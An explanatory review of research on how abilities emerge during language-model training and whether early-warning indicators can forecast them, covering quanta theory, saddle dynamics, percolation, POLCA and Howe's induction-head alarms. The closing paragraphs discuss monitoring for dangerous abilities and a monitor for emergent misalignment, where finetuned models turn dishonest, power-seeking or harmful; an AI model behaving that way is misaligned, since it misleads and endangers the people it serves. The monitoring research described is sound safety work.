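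The second line replaces a sum over the remaining quanta with an integral. The avoidable loss is therefore a power law in n. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−α), like an ordinary scaling law. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the avoidable loss falls as S^(−α/(α + 1)), where S is the number of training steps.

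For example, let α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, and suppose that the model learns the first quantum at step 100. It then learns the k-th at step 100 · k²:

| Training step | Quanta learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need the eighth quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 25,600 | 16 | 0.04 | 0 |

The average loss falls by nearly half each time the number of training steps quadruples. Learning the eighth quantum at step 6,400 removes all the loss on its tokens but lowers the average by less than 0.01.

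### Five hundred parity problems, then real text

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task that met its assumptions. They combined 500 sparse parity problems, each depending on its own three bits out of 100, and made some problems much more common than others (α was 0.4). The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different problems, while the average loss fell smoothly.

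A problem half as common as another took about 1.75 times as long to learn. The theory predicted twice as long, so the average loss fell faster than expected. More generally, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, as it would if the token depended on a single quantum. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, which they suggest is because these tokens depend on several quanta. That explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any falling curve. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and accept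 that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

They also looked for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted well and grouped those whose losses depended on the weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing number sequences. According to the theory, a plot of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which the researchers consider compatible because their method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But the slope is −(α + 1), and α was 0.083 for these models, so the uncertainty is more than twice α. The measured slope implies an α of 0.24, at which a tenfold increase in parameters would remove 42 per cent of the avoidable loss, compared with 17 per cent at 0.083.

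If the theory is right, the indicator to watch is how often a skill would help to predict the training text. Michaud and colleagues suggest that estimating this frequency could help forecast abilities. One could test the theory by training models on texts that differ only in how often one skill is useful. If models did not learn the skill later when it was useful less often, the theory would be wrong about the order of learning. The theory would also be in doubt if models learned equally useful skills at very different times, which might happen because some attention patterns are hard to find.

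Testing whether learning is discrete would require training models with many random seeds at each size and looking at the individual runs. Michaud and colleagues propose checking whether the average loss over seeds falls smoothly, but a smooth average can result from runs that each either succeed or fail, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

### Growth that starts from almost nothing

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that steps can arise without indivisible units. They studied deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by successive tables of weights. These networks can learn only linear relationships, but their progress during training is far from linear because the layers affect one another's learning.

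The relationship between inputs and correct outputs can be split into modes, each of which pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs. A mode's strength s measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the training data. In data about living things, for example, one mode might separate plants from animals. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, the network learns each mode independently of the others.

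Take a network with two layers of weights, and let a and b be the strengths with which they carry a mode. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. During training:

τ · (growth of a) = b · (s − ab)

τ · (growth of b) = a · (s − ab)

where τ sets the unit of time. Each layer learns slowly while the other is weak. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

τ · (growth of u) = 2u · (s − u)

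u(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value. This is an S-shaped curve. At first u grows exponentially, but it starts so small that it stays negligible for a long time. With s and τ both equal to 1:

| Starting value u₀ | Time until 10% learned | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.000001 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau but not the rise. The loss on the mode, ½(s − u)², plateaus at the same time. Singh and colleagues explain the induction circuit in the same way, but with three factors instead of two.

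The time needed to learn a mode of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first. When u₀ is one millionth, the network has learned 90 per cent of a mode of strength 1 by time 8.0, but it reaches 10 per cent of a mode of strength 0.5 only at time 10.9. The loss barely changes in between. If many modes have similar strengths, the network learns them at overlapping times and the total loss looks smooth. This may also explain the order of learning in the quanta model. If a mode's strength is proportional to its frequency, the network learns common modes first, and learning times are roughly proportional to 1/frequency, as Michaud and colleagues assumed.

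### From saddle to saddle

These plateaus occur near saddles, which are settings of the weights where the loss has no slope but would fall if the weights moved in the right direction. One saddle is where all the weights are zero. A network with small starting weights begins near it and slowly moves away as its strongest mode grows. It then approaches another saddle, where it has learned that mode and almost nothing else, and stays nearby until the next mode has grown.

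*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) calculates that the time spent near each saddle is proportional to log(1/ρ), where ρ is the scale of the small starting weights. Moving to the next saddle takes a roughly fixed time.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to other networks. If a small network would stop learning at some solution, a larger network of the same design can represent that solution too, for instance by giving its extra units zero weights, and its loss also has no slope there. Training can therefore pass through solutions that need one unit, then two, and so on. A unit is a neuron, an image filter or an attention head, depending on the architecture. The paper demonstrates this in several kinds of network, including one with a simplified form of attention.

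The cause of the delays depends on the architecture. In linear networks, they come from differences in strength between the data's modes. If the starting weights have size ε, then by the time the strongest mode (strength s₁) has grown to full size, the next (strength s₂) has reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For example, if ε is one millionth and s₂ is half of s₁, the second mode has only reached 0.001, so a long plateau follows. If s₂ is 90 per cent of s₁, it has already reached about 0.25, and the two steps merge. In the simplified attention network, the delays come from differences between the heads' starting weights.

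The indicator here is u, the strength of the next mode in the weights. In the example where u₀ is one millionth, halfway through the time the network takes to half-learn the mode, u has grown a thousandfold but the loss has fallen by only 0.2 per cent. On a logarithmic plot, u would follow a straight line that a forecaster could extend if they already knew which mode to measure.

Changing the scale of the starting weights would test whether saddles cause the plateaus. If smaller starting weights did not lengthen the plateaus, saddles would probably not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues note that networks of the same design can also learn smoothly from other starting weights.

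The theory is still far from covering realistic transformers. Saxe and colleagues found that their formula also fitted a small nonlinear network reasonably well, but they warn that this probably depends on the task. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), experiments with deep nonlinear networks show several plateaus, but earlier theoretical work on such networks relied on their equivalence to linear ones. Proving that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training is an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

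### When separate facts join up

A network could also learn suddenly because the facts it has seen become connected. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* tests this idea with a two-layer transformer and an invented language. The language has a grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Properties belong to classes, as walking belongs to people but not to telephones. Each entity appeared in training with only 15 per cent of its class's properties, so the model never saw most valid pairs. It had to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words.

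The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, it quickly learned which entities go with which verbs, and it got better at unscrambling shortly afterwards. The losses on individual tasks dropped at these points, while the total loss looked smoother.

The model took longer to learn descriptive properties. Its accuracy stayed a little above 10 per cent, about the rate for guessing at random among ten classes, until roughly step 10,000, then climbed steadily to 30 to 35 per cent. The researchers estimate that memorised pairs alone could have given at most 20 per cent, so the model must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

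To explain this, they draw a graph that links each entity to every property it has appeared with. Suppose the training text contains a man who walks, a man who is stoic and a lawyer who walks. The graph then has a path from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", so the model could infer that lawyers can be stoic. If only telephones ring, no path leads from "lawyer" to "rings".

With few lines, the graph consists of small, separate clusters. Percolation theory describes how a large cluster forms once the number of lines passes a threshold. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the chance that any given line is present. An entity leads to about pK properties, and each of those leads to about pE entities. A cluster can keep growing once the product of these numbers exceeds 1, so at the threshold:

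(pK) · (pE) = 1, and therefore p = 1/√(EK)

The graph then has about √(EK) lines. For one class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of 162,000 possible pairs. If training adds pairs at a steady rate, the number of steps before the transition should be proportional to √K when E is fixed, so four times as many properties should double the delay.

The researchers varied the number of properties, K, between 14,800 and 38,800. The curves for descriptive properties lined up when they divided the number of steps by √K, as the theory predicts, although the predicted delay changes by a factor of only 1.6 over this range. For reasons the researchers can't explain, the transition for unscrambling descriptive sentences moved with K^1.5 instead, and with nearly K² when they doubled the number of entities.

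The formula also does badly at predicting when the transition happens, as opposed to how that time changes with K. Each batch had 128 sentences, about a quarter of them descriptive. At that rate, the model would have seen the roughly 4,000 pairs needed across all ten classes after about 130 steps, long before it began to generalise. It may need to see a pair more than once, but that would change how the predicted delay grows with K. If it needed two sightings, the delay should grow roughly as K^0.75.

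This theory's indicator is a direct test of the shared structure, such as how often the model pairs entities with valid properties. A decisive experiment would keep the amount of text fixed but choose the pairs so that each class stayed split into separate clusters. If the model still learned to combine entities and properties from different clusters, percolation could not be the explanation. The researchers suggest looking for such structures in Pythia's checkpoints but have not done so. That test would be much harder because nobody has a complete graph of the facts in ordinary text.

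### Looking for steps under a smooth curve

If many steps lie beneath a smooth loss curve, it should be possible to find them by splitting the curve up. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this with a method called POLCA. It divides the loss by example and also by the direction in which the weights moved:

change in loss on one example ≈ sum over directions of (slope of its loss along the direction × distance moved along it)

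POLCA adds a small correction for curvature. The directions are those along which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.20 while movement in another raises it by 0.15, the total falls by only 0.05, which hides two larger changes. The researchers add up the changes over training for each direction, then group the examples with similar curves.

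They tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position, but not by whether the digit needed a carry. POLCA found both. The researchers also counted the groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning one that began after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss curve was flat:

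| Curves used for grouping | Tokens with a carry in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

In random sums, slightly under half of the tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so the 51 per cent from ordinary loss is close to what chance would give. The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because the researchers tuned the grouping on this task and POLCA had up to 50 directions in which to find a pure group. Random directions separated the carries almost as well but revealed few late breakthroughs, so the choice of directions matters mainly for detecting late breakthroughs.

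The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they analysed, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The curves for these tokens changed suddenly along one direction, while their ordinary loss fell smoothly. When the researchers grouped tokens by ordinary loss instead, they found only a simpler skill, continuing nouns made up of several tokens, and saw no breakthroughs except very early in training.

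These results support the idea that a smooth curve can hide steps, but they don't favour one theory over another. They are weaker evidence of sudden learning than the word "breakthrough" suggests, because the formula used to date breakthroughs, which Chen and colleagues used for BERT, gives an onset for every curve, even a gentle one. A step in one direction can also be cancelled by an opposite change in another. In the Wikipedia model, some groups moved in opposite directions at the same time.

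Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied POLCA only to small models, for which they could save frequent checkpoints and calculate the directions. They did not intervene on the directions they found. A causal test would be to keep the weights from moving along the direction linked to carrying during training, then check whether the model still learned to add digits that don't need a carry but failed on those that do.

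## Can an indicator predict an ability before it appears?

An indicator can predict an ability before it appears, but so far only a short way ahead, and only for abilities that researchers already understood or could train a model to have. Across model sizes, the best-tested method predicted jumps in models trained with two to four times as much compute as those it was based on. Within a single training run, Howe predicted when small transformers would learn to copy, with about 15 per cent of the wait remaining. Both predictions used only information from before the jump, unlike methods for finding hidden steps in a finished run.

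### Moving the jump to weaker models

If every existing model scores at chance on a test, extending the trend can't show when scores will start to rise. PassUntil can find successes too rare for an ordinary test to detect, but it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) instead uses finetuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Finetuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, so the jump appears in weaker models. Finetuning on more examples shifts the jump to even weaker models.

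Snell and colleagues describe the score as a flat line that bends upwards:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. Finetuning on D examples changes E according to what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They fit the constants to finetuned models, then set D to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast for models without any finetuning. In this made-up case, k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.70:

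| Examples | Loss at which scores start to rise |
|---|---|
| 5,000 (finetuning) | 2.13 |
| 500 (finetuning) | 2.01 |
| 8 (in the prompt) | 1.80 |

A researcher whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could measure the first two rows and calculate the third.

The test used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues fitted the law only to the smallest model, which scored at or near chance on all four benchmarks, and checked its forecasts against the larger ones. Every forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which scores began to rise. That tolerance is fairly generous, since by the researchers' own conversion for the LLaMA 2 models, 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from about 325 billion.

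They then removed the later checkpoints from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Benchmark | Compute of the first model past the jump, relative to the best model in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These figures are based on the earliest successful prediction, although on GSM8K a later attempt with more checkpoints narrowly failed. OpenAI has predicted scores at a thousand times more compute, but for an ability that its smaller models already had.

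Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. The largest LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16 per cent of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that if Meta trained a larger model on the same data, scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

They don't know why finetuning moves the jump. Finetuning may make a mechanism form faster, or it may bring out one that pretraining has already formed. The difference matters for applying the law to a new architecture or training method, where the relation between finetuned and ordinary models might change.

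### How regular are the curves?

Forecasts across sizes work only if scores follow a regular curve, and many don't. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change with loss. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, closely followed the expected form:

score = a · exp(c · loss) + b

On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose in a sudden S-shape.

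The 39 per cent figure is the share of complete curves that were fitted well, not a success rate for forecasts. Even a task with a perfectly smooth S-shaped curve counts as irregular, because the early part of the curve gives little idea of where the rise will come. The share also depends on the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training corpora looked better.

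Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, and found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in the training budget on several popular benchmarks. Predicting accuracy directly worked better than predicting loss first and converting it, because errors in the two steps compound. Both results can be right, since a regular curve on selected benchmarks under one training recipe doesn't imply regular curves elsewhere.

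Some irregularity may also come from badly tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law for loss when they tried only four combinations of training settings per model size, and they needed 256 to find an accurate one. Few studies of emergence tune their small models nearly that thoroughly.

### Reading an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still find the right next step plausible once it has read the steps before it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, turned this into a measurement. They gave models solutions written by stronger models and recorded how well each model predicted every token:

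proxy metric = Σ (weight of token t × score on token t) / Σ (weight of token t)

For example, a score might record whether the expert's token was among the model's five most probable tokens, and a weighting might count rare tokens more heavily. Combining ten scores with eight weightings gives 80 proxy metrics, all computed by running the model once on each solution.

A combination of these metrics ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. Patel and colleagues chose the combination using four benchmarks and tested it on two others, but they compared finished models and did not forecast abilities.

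For a forecast, they used checkpoints of OLMo 3, an openly published model with 7 billion parameters. From the first 80,000 training steps they fitted curves relating accuracy to a proxy metric, to loss or to the number of steps, then applied the curves to step 1.4 million. The errors, in percentage points of accuracy, varied a good deal:

| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
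| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metric had less than half the average error, but it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and no one could have known beforehand which five. A real forecast also requires predicting the proxy metric's future value. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the metric over a fourfold increase in compute with an average error of 3 per cent of its range.

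This result suggests that proxy metrics can forecast further improvement, but it is weaker evidence that they can forecast a jump. The researchers didn't single out tasks on which the model was still at chance, and they didn't extrapolate accuracy on the difficult reasoning benchmarks. The proxy also may not measure the ability faithfully. A model that is given a correct solution never has to recover from its own mistakes, and it may predict the expert's wording well without being able to find the next step itself.

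*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also replaces average loss with more detailed information. It trains a separate network to predict a range for a model's later accuracy from the model's earlier test scores and the probabilities it assigns to individual tokens.

### Thirty runs and two alarms

None of these methods predicts the step at which a particular run will acquire an ability. Howe has predicted it for copying, although the blog post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* states that nobody can. In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an invented language with the same settings but different seeds. The formula in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses only batch and context size, so it predicts the same point in training for all 30 and can't explain why some learned to copy earlier than others.

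The event to predict was the first time repetition improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. The indicator was a first-layer attention head reaching a score of 0.10 for attention to the previous token.

To count false alarms, Howe added 15 blocked runs, in which the event could not happen. Ten of the models trained on the same language without repetition, so they had nothing to copy. The other five had only one layer, which is too few to form the induction circuit.

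Howe compared the attention alarm with a rule based on training loss, and gave the loss rule the best threshold that anyone could have picked with hindsight:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The two rules ranked the runs equally well, but the loss rule mostly detected copying when the model was already learning it. In at least one run, it went off 25 steps too late. The slight improvements in copying before the jump had almost no correlation with its timing (−0.03). Neither the attention alarm nor a combined alarm that also required some copying went off in any of the ten runs without repetition.

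The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would have given an error of at most 875 steps. This is a useful baseline for judging the alarm. Howe used the forecast errors from 15 runs to set an interval meant to contain 90 per cent of events. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 of the other runs.

Howe then fixed the rule and published it before training new models under changed conditions:

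| Change | Events within the forecast interval | Median lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| Language with different word-to-word probabilities | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

These tests were blind because Howe could no longer adjust the rule to fit the results. The record of what came first is in Howe's own public code repository, not with an independent registry.

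Published language models show the same order of events. In the original Pythia runs that Howe examined, the previous-token head had formed by 1.07 billion tokens, when the models still gained almost nothing from repetition. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, they copied well. OLMo and OLMo 2 also had checkpoints with the head but without the ability. Howe notes that collections of published models usually have one run per configuration, too few to test forecasts for individual seeds. The runs from van der Wal and colleagues include enough seeds but no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, where Howe found the change in the original runs.

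### The trap language

The attention alarm worked in the first language partly because the previous-token head was useful there only for copying. Apart from repetition, each token depended only on the one before it, so attending further back helped only with copying. In the ten runs without repetition, the head's score never exceeded 0.061. Howe had expected the head to form anyway and reports that this prediction was wrong.

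Howe then built a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. Looking back now helped with ordinary prediction, whether or not the model could copy. Howe again trained ten models that had no opportunity to learn copying:

| Alarm rule | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 10 of 10 |
| Previous-token head and slight copying at the same evaluation | 0 of 10 |

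The false alarms came between steps 650 and 4,400. Slight copying was also unreliable on its own, because it briefly set off a premature alarm in two of the ten runs that later copied. The combined signal ranked those ten runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The head's score correctly measured attention to the previous token in both languages, but it was a faithful indicator of copying only in the first. The problem would have stayed hidden no matter how many forecasts succeeded in that language. Revealing it required runs in which the head was useful but copying was impossible.

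Ordinary text resembles the trap language because the previous token helps to predict most of it, so a forecaster who watched only that head in a real language model should expect false alarms. The combined signal requires the model to copy a little already. It can therefore be used to predict that a faint ability is about to become strong, but not to predict an ability before any trace of it appears.

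The trap language was also Howe's third attempt. One earlier version was too hard for the models to learn, and the other gave them so much else to learn that induction didn't form in time. With only ten blocked runs, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### The last sixth of the wait

The first rule predicted that the event would come 975 steps after the alarm, whatever the training settings. Howe tested this by changing the settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The rule had passed the two blind tests only because the changes made in those tests had not altered the overall speed of learning much.

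The proportion was much more stable. Across 80 runs in both languages, the median alarm came 84.3 per cent of the way to the event. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the new rule:

step of the event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

Howe set the forecast interval at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For two possible alarms, the old and new rules give:

| Alarm at step | Fixed rule | 1.19 rule | Interval for the 1.19 rule |
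|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,975 | 5,950 | 5,550 to 6,800 |
| 12,000 | 12,975 | 14,280 | 13,320 to 16,320 |

The rules agree for the fast run and differ by 1,305 steps for the slow one.

In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, all five events fell within the new interval. This test was easier than it sounds because the interval was wide enough to include every ratio from the previous 80 runs, while the five new ratios lay between 1.16 and 1.23. At the original settings, a typical alarm near step 5,550 would give an interval almost 1,400 steps wide, compared with the 1,750-step range that contained all 30 events. The new rule still works when training changes, but at those settings it loses most of the precision that made the alarm better than a guess.

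Nobody knows why the alarm comes about five-sixths of the way through. Howe suggests that the things a model could learn compete for influence over its weights, and that this competition slows the head and the rest of the circuit together. No experiment has tested that explanation, and the fraction might differ for another ability or architecture.

### Forecasts that broke

Before turning to language, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 runs of small networks that learned modular arithmetic or recognised handwritten digits. On ordinary runs, a forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay before generalisation. It raised no alarms in blocked runs.

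Howe then applied the forecaster to runs with altered training, some of which held the overall size of the weights at values where ordinary runs never generalised. It no longer gave advance warning, because it relied on weight size to avoid false alarms and the altered training had broken the link between weight size and generalisation. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms. The best repair combined this probe with a range of weight sizes that Howe had derived from earlier experiments on the mechanism, and it gave 12,400 steps of warning.

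Thresholds fitted to digits didn't work for arithmetic, and vice versa. In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate below 5 per cent, because the blocked networks showed stronger signs of progress than the successful networks did before generalising.

A probe that needed no labelled examples first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a second test, for which Howe had fixed the criteria beforehand, it raised false alarms in new blocked runs. Within individual runs, it had largely been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of generalisation. The same objection applies to Xu's comparison of runs with and without weight decay.

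*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes another early indicator that can be measured without knowing the circuit. Spectral entropy, which is closely related to effective rank, measures how evenly a network's representations spread over the available directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each of ten transformer runs on modular arithmetic, it fell below 0.609 before the network generalised, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. When the researchers prevented the fall, generalisation was delayed by about 5,000 steps, so the fall seems to affect when the network generalises.

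But it also fell in networks without attention that never generalised, so a monitor based on the fall alone would have raised false alarms. The threshold also changed with the task, to 0.655 for combining permutations, so someone has to examine finished runs of a task before setting the threshold for it.

### An ability with no known circuit

Barez and colleagues conclude in their review that early-warning signals must be tested on future events before they can be considered reliable. Howe's blind tests do this, but only for one ability in two-layer transformers trained on invented languages, and researchers had already understood the circuit for years. Howe does not claim that the method works for the largest models.

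To find the circuit behind a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, developers would first need a model that has the ability. If no such model existed, they could try to produce the ability by finetuning a weaker one, as Snell and colleagues did for ordinary tasks, often with only a few hundred examples. That would mean deliberately building a dangerous model. The circuit that finetuning produces might also differ from the one that pretraining would form in a larger model, and an alarm based on it would then monitor the wrong components.

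They would then need blocked runs, which are feasible at a larger scale than Howe's. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on text from which researchers had removed material related to biological threats. The models, which had 6.9 billion parameters according to Barez and colleagues, scored no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the subject. An alarm for the dangerous ability should not go off in models like these. A trap would be harder to build, because the training text would have to include plenty of harmless biology that uses the same components.

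Howe's final rules raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but the true rate could still be nearly 9 per cent. Even at 5 per cent, a developer watching for 100 separate abilities would expect five false alarms in a run that acquired none of them. Developers also train their largest model only once, so they would have to calibrate the alarm on smaller models and recheck it after any change that affects the speed of learning.

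Researchers can monitor a model without knowing the circuit, but the warning may come no earlier than it would from an ordinary test. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored models for a change in behaviour rather than a new ability. Finetuning a model on narrow material, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each of seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal representations by comparing prompts that told the model to show the trait with prompts that told it to do the opposite. They then measured how far finetuning had moved the model along each direction.

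On 468 checkpoints from runs with new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm at or before the point where harmful answers became common enough to count as dangerous. Developers could therefore use it to decide when to run more expensive behavioural tests, but the count of 20 does not show how many alarms came before that point. Nghiem and colleagues also calibrated the monitor on runs in which the harmful behaviour had already appeared, and no such runs exist for an ability that no model has yet shown.
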